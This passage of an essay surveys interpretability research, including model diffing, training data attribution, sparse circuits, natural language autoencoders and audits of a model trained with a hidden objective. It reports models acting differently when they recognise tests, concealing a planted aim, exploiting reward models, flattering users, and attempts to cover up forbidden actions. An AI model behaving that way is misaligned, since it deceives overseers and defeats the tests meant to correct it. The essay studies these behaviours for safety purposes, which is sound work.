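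Variables are easier to find in an ordinary program because most bytes (groups of eight bits) hold a single thing. Processors operate on whole bytes, so scattering a variable's bits around memory would be inefficient. Olah thinks that operations such as max(0, …) have a similar effect on networks because they act on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give each neuron its own feature. Polysemantic neurons show that this effect is often too weak. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across neurons, which is like looking for variables whose bits are scattered around memory.

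### The missing tools

In the 2025 essay for Goodfire, Eric Ho extends the comparison from understanding programs to maintaining them. Programmers expect to be able to understand, edit and debug an application, and Ho says these abilities seem "almost laughably basic" until one realises that AI developers don't really have them. The essay calls for counterparts to three tools:

- **Git diff** lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program.
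- **A stack trace** lists the chain of functions that were running when a program failed.
- **A debugger** lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its variables.

Ho also wants to trace bad behaviour back to the training data that caused it. The main example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model felt "off", but the company had no good way to turn that impression into a list of what had changed.

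### Model diffing

Comparing two networks weight by weight is easy but nearly useless. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, can change billions of weights slightly, and a list of those changes is as hard to read as the weights themselves. Model diffing instead compares what the two networks represent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) argues that this may be easier than explaining a whole model. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited.

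Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a very simple diff on 33 fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, others had trained on bad medical advice, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

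d = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They translated d into words and also steered the model by adding a multiple of d to its activations. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". They gave such results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent could also question the model and its original version.

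| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad aim | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the diff | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the diff | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the diff | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on a commercial update. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces. The update that made ChatGPT flatter people was closer to ordinary chat training than to fine-tuning on a single topic such as cake baking.

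A crosscoder resembles an SAE but learns a single list of features for two models, with a separate direction for each model. If a feature's directions have lengths a and b in models A and B, then a/(a + b) is near 1 when the feature belongs to A, near 0 when it belongs to B, and near ½ when they share it. Training favours shared features because they help to rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the list for each model and fixed the other model's directions at zero there.

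Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One feature found only in Qwen represented the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) reports that the method found this feature in all five runs. According to the same article, a programmer might review fifty changed lines in a program of a million, but a crosscoder can flag thousands of features, of which only a few may matter. Unlike git diff, which is exact, a crosscoder can also miss real differences and report false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accepted more false differences in order to miss fewer real ones.

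Other methods look for differences in what models write. Goodfire magnifies the effect of an update while the model generates text. For each possible next word, the method takes the model's scores before and after the update and calculates:

magnified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The scores are logarithmic, so if an update raised a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, setting α to 1 would raise it again to about one in a thousand. Testers could then find a rare fault in far fewer attempts.

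It isn't clear how much crosscoders add to such simple methods. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues improved the crosscoder and tested it on ten specially trained models. The new version did better than methods based on SAEs but only as well as methods that don't use SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looks at methods that need no access to a model's internals, and its title gives the main finding.

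Even so, developers have begun to use model diffing. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise during training that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using an SAE with two million features. Features for misaligned personas became more active and those for a helpful assistant became less active. Experiments showed that both affected the model's behaviour.

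### Tracing behaviour to training data

Programmers can use the command git blame to find which past change introduced a line of code. The counterpart for networks is training data attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates two questions that attribution can address: whether a model memorised a particular example, and how much an example influenced a particular behaviour. The second is harder to answer because an example can influence a model without appearing in its output.

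Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and several intermediate versions. In one stage, the model trained on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

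To find the pairs responsible, the researchers subtracted the activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer to the same request. They averaged this difference over 150 requests to get a direction for the behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the answer marked as worse from those for the answer marked as better, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result aligned with that direction. Many of the top pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better.

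They tested the ranking by changing the data and training the model again.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Retraining makes this a causal test. The ranking itself cost only about $30 of computing and beat two more expensive methods, one of which used a language model to judge each pair. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, and removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. The sycophancy probably came from a slight slant across a very large number of examples, so there was no equivalent of a faulty line of code to find.

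Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution methods in a case where the right answer was known. A small model learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", partly because Nautiyal had rewarded some of its early answers for containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal then used several methods to try to identify the rewarded answers from gradients, which show how each answer would change the weights. The methods did more than four times better than chance, but ranking answers by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well, and on two runs out of three it matched or beat the best method. The methods had mostly detected the steps at which the model learned anything, and among the answers from those steps they did no better than chance.

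One researcher ran this experiment on one small model, but the control served the same purpose as scrambling the weights had for saliency maps. Without the control, a result four times better than chance would have looked like success.

A more ambitious version, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), traces individual attention heads and features back to training examples, and checks the results by removing or adding examples. Goodfire also wants to run the analysis in reverse, to predict what a model will learn from a set of preference data before anyone trains on it.

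Engineers at OpenAI traced an odd habit in its commercial models to their training without needing to look inside the network. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the models had started to mention goblins in their metaphors. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, a training reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to other personalities, perhaps because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training data.

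OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to instruct its coding assistant not to mention goblins. The engineers had found the cause by counting words and comparing outputs, much as a programmer might search a server's logs. That worked because the symptom was a single unusual word, which is much easier to count than deception or flattery would be.

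### Circuit tracing as a debugger

In one sense researchers have had a debugger for years, because they can stop a network at any layer, read or change any activation, and let it continue. But they lack the variable names, like a programmer debugging a binary without its source code. Attribution graphs supply some names and connect them. They are the closest thing to a stack trace for a single answer, though Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts.

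Others are building on the idea. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses it to check that step. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) looks for the SAE features behind a model's misaligned answers.

The clearest example of somebody finding a bug by reading a circuit comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list was nested inside another, with two. The researchers traced this to a circuit with seven nodes (single neurons or similar small parts) and four connections:

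1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far and treats the average as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets.

The flaw is in the second step, because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. In simplified numbers, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two among forty give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect and made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the bug wasn't limited to models with few weights.

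The researchers read the mechanism, predicted a failure they had not seen, and then confirmed it, which is what a debugger should make possible. Their work is also one of the better examples of theory that predicts new cases, though only for a very simple task.

### Compiled networks and sparse networks

Like a debugger, an interpretability tool that gives wrong readings is worse than none, so these tools need testing on networks whose workings are already known. The staircase network is one, because somebody chose its weights by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of construction for transformers with a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a working model. Its co-authors included Goodfire's Tom McGrath, then at Google DeepMind.

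One of their examples calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the program's two variables take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first variable depends on one token at a time, so Tracr computes it with a layer of ordinary neurons. The second needs information from earlier tokens, so Tracr uses an attention head to average the first variable over them. The compiler takes both parts from a library of handmade blocks, arranges them in layers and fills in the weights. The finished network has 14 numbers for each token, 12 for the input and one for each variable. Because the network's algorithm is already known, an interpretability tool that reports a different one is wrong.

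Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because Tracr gives every variable its own direction and trained networks probably don't. Lindner and colleagues made their networks more realistic by training them to fit the same computation into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored the less important of the remaining ones in superposition.

Gao and colleagues trained new networks from scratch. They let training determine the algorithm but forced each network to become simpler as it learned. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Having few connections per neuron makes it hard to spread a computation across many neurons. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. These circuits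 were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted its training text equally well.

In one task, the model has to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The models still did their tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze the circuits themselves.

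Nobody wrote these circuits, so they are not ground truth in the way a Tracr program is. They come closer than most explanations, since every connection is visible and a person can check the whole mechanism. Even so, the team picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read and the predictions worse. Increasing the size improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

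They would rather use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of an ordinary model.

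### No specification, no author, no modules

A bug is a difference between what a program does and what it is supposed to do. OpenAI could call the goblins a bug because nobody had wanted them, but the model was producing what its reward had encouraged. AI companies do publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which are specifications of a sort, but these cover the model as a whole. Nobody has specified what any neuron should do, so interpretability researchers can test a circuit only against an explanation that somebody wrote after finding it, whereas a programmer can test a function against its own specification.

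Programs also have authors, who choose names, write comments and can sometimes explain what they meant. They divide programs into modules so that they can change one without breaking the others. Networks are not trained to be modular in this way, and even in the sparse model, the six main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network.

The usual reply is that reverse engineers manage without the source code or the author's help. In 2010, analysts who had neither took apart Stuxnet, a malicious program, and concluded within months that it was meant to sabotage industrial machinery, probably Iran's uranium centrifuges. Olah thinks modules make a program easier to understand but aren't necessary for understanding it. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to read, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".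 Structure doesn't have to come from an author either. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda argues that a network has structure because it has learned an algorithm.

This reply addresses the lack of source code better than the lack of a human author. The people who analysed Stuxnet knew how its processor worked, what compilers usually produce and how programmers tend to solve common problems. Most importantly, they knew that it had variables, because a person had written it. Interpretability researchers know the architecture of their networks just as well, and patterns that recur across models, such as induction heads, might become as useful to them as familiar compiler output is to reverse engineers. But they can't assume that a network has variables, and full access to a machine doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its variables, as two neuroscientists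 discovered when they tried their field's methods on a microprocessor.

### How programming changed after 1968

In October 1968, a NATO committee gathered about fifty programmers, computer scientists and industrialists in Garmisch, Bavaria, to discuss why large programs were so often late, over budget and faulty. The organisers called the subject "software engineering" as a provocation, because programmers had nothing like the theory that engineers use to design bridges. Yet programmers at MIT were using interactive debuggers by the early 1960s, so a field can have at least one of the tools on Ho's list while it is still very immature.

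Much of the later improvement came from changes in how people wrote programs. Edsger Dijkstra and others promoted structured programming, which builds a program from nested blocks and avoids jumps to arbitrary lines. In 1972 David Parnas argued that each module should hide one design decision, so that a programmer could change it without touching the other modules. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs, who had called at Garmisch for catalogues of standard software components, later wrote diff, the program that gave git diff its name. Bell Labs also produced one of the first systems for recording every version of a program. Shared libraries and automated tests became routine much later.

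The results were uneven. Gibbs reported in 1994 that for every six large systems that went into use, two others were cancelled, and in 2015 Shaw still didn't consider software a true engineering discipline. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made the company's program try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty. CrowdStrike withdrew it in under 90 minutes, and its engineers could later identify the exact mistake. Nobody could yet do that for a chatbot that flatters its users. But even with the source code, the specification and the previous version, the engineers hadn't caught the mistake before release.

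Reverse engineering contributed little to these improvements. It remained a specialist skill, useful for malware and for old programs whose source code had been lost, while most programmers made debugging easier by writing readable code. The nearest equivalent in AI is to train networks that people can read, as Gao and colleagues did. Programmers could adopt structured programming with little loss of speed, but an AI company that switched to sparse training today would need at least a hundred times as much computing power to train models as capable as its current ones.

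## The views that neither model fits

Both comparisons treat a full account of a network as the goal, even if researchers can do useful work before reaching it. Pragmatists instead pick a concrete safety problem, learn as much about the network as they need to solve it, and judge their methods by the result. Sceptics doubt that a full account of a large network could be short enough for anyone to understand. They would study networks from the top down, starting with behaviour and broad concepts such as honesty.

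### Planted flaws and practical tests

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made an early case for the pragmatic view in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of online essays. He complained that researchers kept publishing interpretability tools that engineers had no use for. The researchers demonstrated these tools on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and mostly judged an explanation by whether it looked right. Casper wanted them to try each tool on an engineering task, such as finding a fault in a network, and to compare it with simpler methods.

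In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools could reveal the triggers of trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the picture. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, so they knew what the triggers were and could tell whether a tool had worked. The 16 saliency methods they tried often failed, even on pictures that contained the trigger.

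Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar standard after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year. The researchers were improving their scores for reconstruction and sparsity without knowing what better scores were useful for.

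In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some kinds of prompt and tested them on others, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

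| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Much worse than the probe | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs on chat text closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by an SAE than on the originals, so the SAEs were losing some of the information the task needed.

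A little geometry suggests another reason why a short list of features might lose. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations. Suppose the best direction for harmful intent combines n equally important features at right angles to one another. The closest direction that uses only k of them has this similarity to it, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

similarity = √(k/n)

If 80 features matter, a classifier limited to 20 of them can reach a similarity of at most 0.5. The limit makes the classifier readable, but also makes it worse unless the SAE happens to have a feature for exactly the right concept.

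The team stopped giving priority to SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. According to Nanda, they are good for generating explanations nobody had expected, and Smith and colleagues found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, SAEs perform worse than what Nanda calls "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

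### Google DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its aim. They now start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they know they are being tested. Nobody can yet measure success at that, so they look for a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. They choose one by asking whether success at it would make them believe they had got closer to the goal. Reconstruction scores for SAEs did not meet this standard because nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

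Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers therefore looked for a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and subtracted it:

v = (activations for "this is a test" prompts) − (activations for "this is a real user" prompts)

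new activations = old activations − αv

The constant α sets the strength of the change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when the direction was removed. People who knew how to change activations had partly repaired a safety test that had stopped working, without needing an SAE or a circuit.

The 8% is probably not the model's true rate, because the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, such as tone, and subtracting v removes those differences too. But the example is still a good argument for the pragmatic view. The researchers had a problem that the company needed to solve that month, and they made progress on it by reading only one direction.

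The team still allows curiosity-driven research, within limits. Nanda describes choosing a promising setting, such as the records of Gemini 3's training, exploring it for about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task that could test whether the findings are true and useful. If there isn't one, the researchers try another approach or problem.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that this broader work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, and that the name doesn't matter. They think people who have spent years investigating networks have skills that other safety researchers lack. If a company catches a model putting a security flaw into monitoring code, it will need good evidence about whether the model was confused or trying to weaken the monitoring before it reacts. Explaining one such incident is a much smaller task than proving that a model contains no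 deception. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team had done the most to develop the circuits programme, so its change of priorities a year later was a bigger concession. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those work together. The team now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

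Lindsey also gives reasons that concern the models more than the methods. Safety researchers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors will have to look at activations.

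AI systems had also begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says that investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that interpretability researchers are better able to find this out than people who can see only the output.

The team still does some basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. It works at several levels of abstraction and doesn't require every explanation to begin with neurons or SAE features. The new tools that turn activations into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

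### Translating activations into text

A probe usually outputs a single number or word, so a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible probe, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training it requires examples with known answers, which nobody has for most of what activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but it has to squeeze the activations through a piece of text instead of a short list of features. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

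1. The verbaliser takes the activations for one token, h, and writes a description, z.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce the original activations. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. Training changes both copies to make the attempt more accurate.

The loss and the score that the researchers report are:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

score = 1 − loss ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

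The staircase network shows how the score depends on the detail in the descriptions. With both switches up, its three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 1. A reconstructor with access to the network could recover all three numbers from the description "both switches are up". If every description specified only whether any switch was up, the reconstructor would have to use an average for the last three rows of the table, and the score would be about 0.43.

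The example also shows two weaknesses of NLAs. First, the loss doesn't directly penalize made-up details, so the description "both switches are up and it is raining" would score just as well if the reconstructor ignored the rain. Second, mentioning neuron C's activation could improve a description's score even though C has no effect on the light, so an NLA, like a probe, can report information that the network never uses.

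The loss doesn't require z to be readable either, so the two copies could develop a private code. To start them off in ordinary language, the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean.

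Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether the model used what they mentioned. They returned to the rhyme in which Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit", this time using Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the NLA's description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

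That might only mean that the change made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it must have altered something the model used to choose its answer.

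NLAs have also helped find a fault in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, often before there was any plausible clue to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

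The descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces often contain mistakes. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that these could be wrong in the same way.

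Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used NLAs to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe the model's belief, so they changed circumstances that should affect it, such as by making a test more realistic, and checked that the NLA's reports changed as expected. The reports suggested that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

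The low figure for real conversations is fairly good evidence that false alarms are rare there. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of q per token, the rate per transcript would be 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰, which is below 1% only if q is below about 0.02%. But false alarms could still be more common on test questions, because these look like test questions whether or not that affects the model.

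### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test of usefulness, which Amodei cited in support of an "MRI for AI". The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of doing whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training.

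The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim as well as specific behaviors.

Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Some of the successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its aim. When people who knew the aim later compared methods, some of the tricks worked without access to the model's internals. For example, the model had learned to hide its aim when writing as the assistant,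 but sometimes revealed it when writing the user's side of a conversation.

The experiment showed that audits can succeed, but not how much interpretability contributed. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools worked by leading auditors to the incriminating training data. An auditor can't count on finding such data, because it may be extremely rare or may not exist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI auditors that had no access to the training data. With NLAs, the auditors identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Pragmatists ask for this kind of result, a large improvement on a task with a known answer. But even the best auditors failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a model whose aim shows in dozens of odd habits. An aim that rarely affected behaviour might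 be much harder to find.

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation it describes, so running one on every token of a long conversation is impractical, and investigators have to choose which activations to examine.

### Objections from people who want the whole mechanism

Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse networks at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few of its variables. Each attempt reveals a little, and a programmer can stay on the wrong track for a long time, while a debugger shows immediately which assumptions are false. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models, so he prefers knowledge that will still apply to future systems.

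The test-awareness result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the second concern. Subtracting v worked because a simple comparison of prompts could reveal how that model represented "this is a test". A later model might represent it in several ways, or in a way that its developers' prompts didn't reveal. The method would then fail, and the developers might trust the reassuring test result. They could anticipate this problem if they had a theory of how models come to represent such things. Nobody has one, and pragmatists can reply that fully reverse-engineering today's models wouldn't necessarily produce one either.

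In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to its whole approach to choosing problems. He doubted that important discoveries come from asking in advance which work will have the most impact. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially before they had them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that most progress in the world comes from modest, practical steps, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody finds a deep theory of intelligence. Both are claims about the history of science in general, and a list of famous discoveries can't settle them because it leaves out the curious people who discovered nothing.

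The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific criticism. It argues that looking inside a model takes time and computing power, and that a pragmatist then has to outperform methods that avoid this work by using only the model's inputs and outputs. Over time, only the work that outperforms those methods survives, whether or not it helps anybody understand the model better. The post counts NLAs as a failure by both standards, because a reader can't trace which part of the activations produced a description, and the description may be false.

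The verdict on NLAs seems too harsh, given the auditing results, but the worry about what survives is fair. Some of the best evidence for it comes from how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own tool. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To check, the researchers made an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends in 91" outweighing those for the calculator's result. An earlier, more ambitious programme had developed that method, which might not have existed if everyone had judged SAEs only by whether they beat probes.

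Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't ask others to give up on more ambitious goals, and say they can't rule out that these would work with enough time and investment. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with pragmatists that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but says both visions are missing something.

### Why a network may have no short explanation

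Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further than the pragmatists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the field's results have been disappointing and that better tools won't fix this, because complex systems such as brains and the weather rarely reduce to a short account of their parts. A large language model takes up an enormous amount of storage and has learned about a vast number of things. A person could grasp a complete explanation of it only if nearly all of this could be compressed away.

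A counting argument partly supports these views. If forty switches control a light, they have about a trillion settings. A rule for the light specifies whether it is on or off at each setting, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible rules. There are fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,001 descriptions of up to a million bits, so almost none of the rules has a description that short. Nobody can therefore assume, in general, that a network's behaviour has a short explanation.

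However, training tends to find regular rules rather than random ones, and a regular rule can often be stated in a sentence, such as "the light is on when exactly one of the forty switches is up". A language model is probably a mixture of many memorised facts, which no explanation could shorten much, and mechanisms such as induction heads, which take a paragraph to explain and apply to any text. Elhage and colleagues made a similar distinction about their one-layer model. An explanation of the mechanisms might be enough for an auditor, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger against hoping for a complete account than against hoping for a useful one.

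They recommend studying networks at a higher level, as meteorologists study storms without following every molecule. Their preferred method is representation engineering, described in a 2023 paper of that name by Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks. To study honesty, for instance, a researcher gives a model pairs of prompts that call for honest and dishonest behaviour, compares the activations, and extracts the direction in which they differ. The researcher can then use that direction to monitor or steer the model. Anthropic's researchers used much the same method to find the direction for test awareness, so the pragmatists' favourite example also supports the sceptics' method.

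Gases are perhaps the best precedent for working from the top down. Robert Boyle published the relation between a gas's pressure and its volume in 1662, about two centuries before physicists could explain it well in terms of molecules. But a gas has a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, that summarise what its molecules do, and nobody has shown that a network's "honesty" is a quantity of that kind. Researchers who start from a concept also find only what they thought to look for, and Nanda found SAEs more useful than probes when researchers don't know what to look for.

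When Google DeepMind announced its change of course, Hendrycks commented that "this outcome was entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems several years earlier. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the related charge that it has led to no major innovations. It cites Zeiler and Fergus' improved image classifier and the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better state space models, a rival to the transformer. These successes made models more capable, but didn't necessarily make them easier to oversee.

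### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

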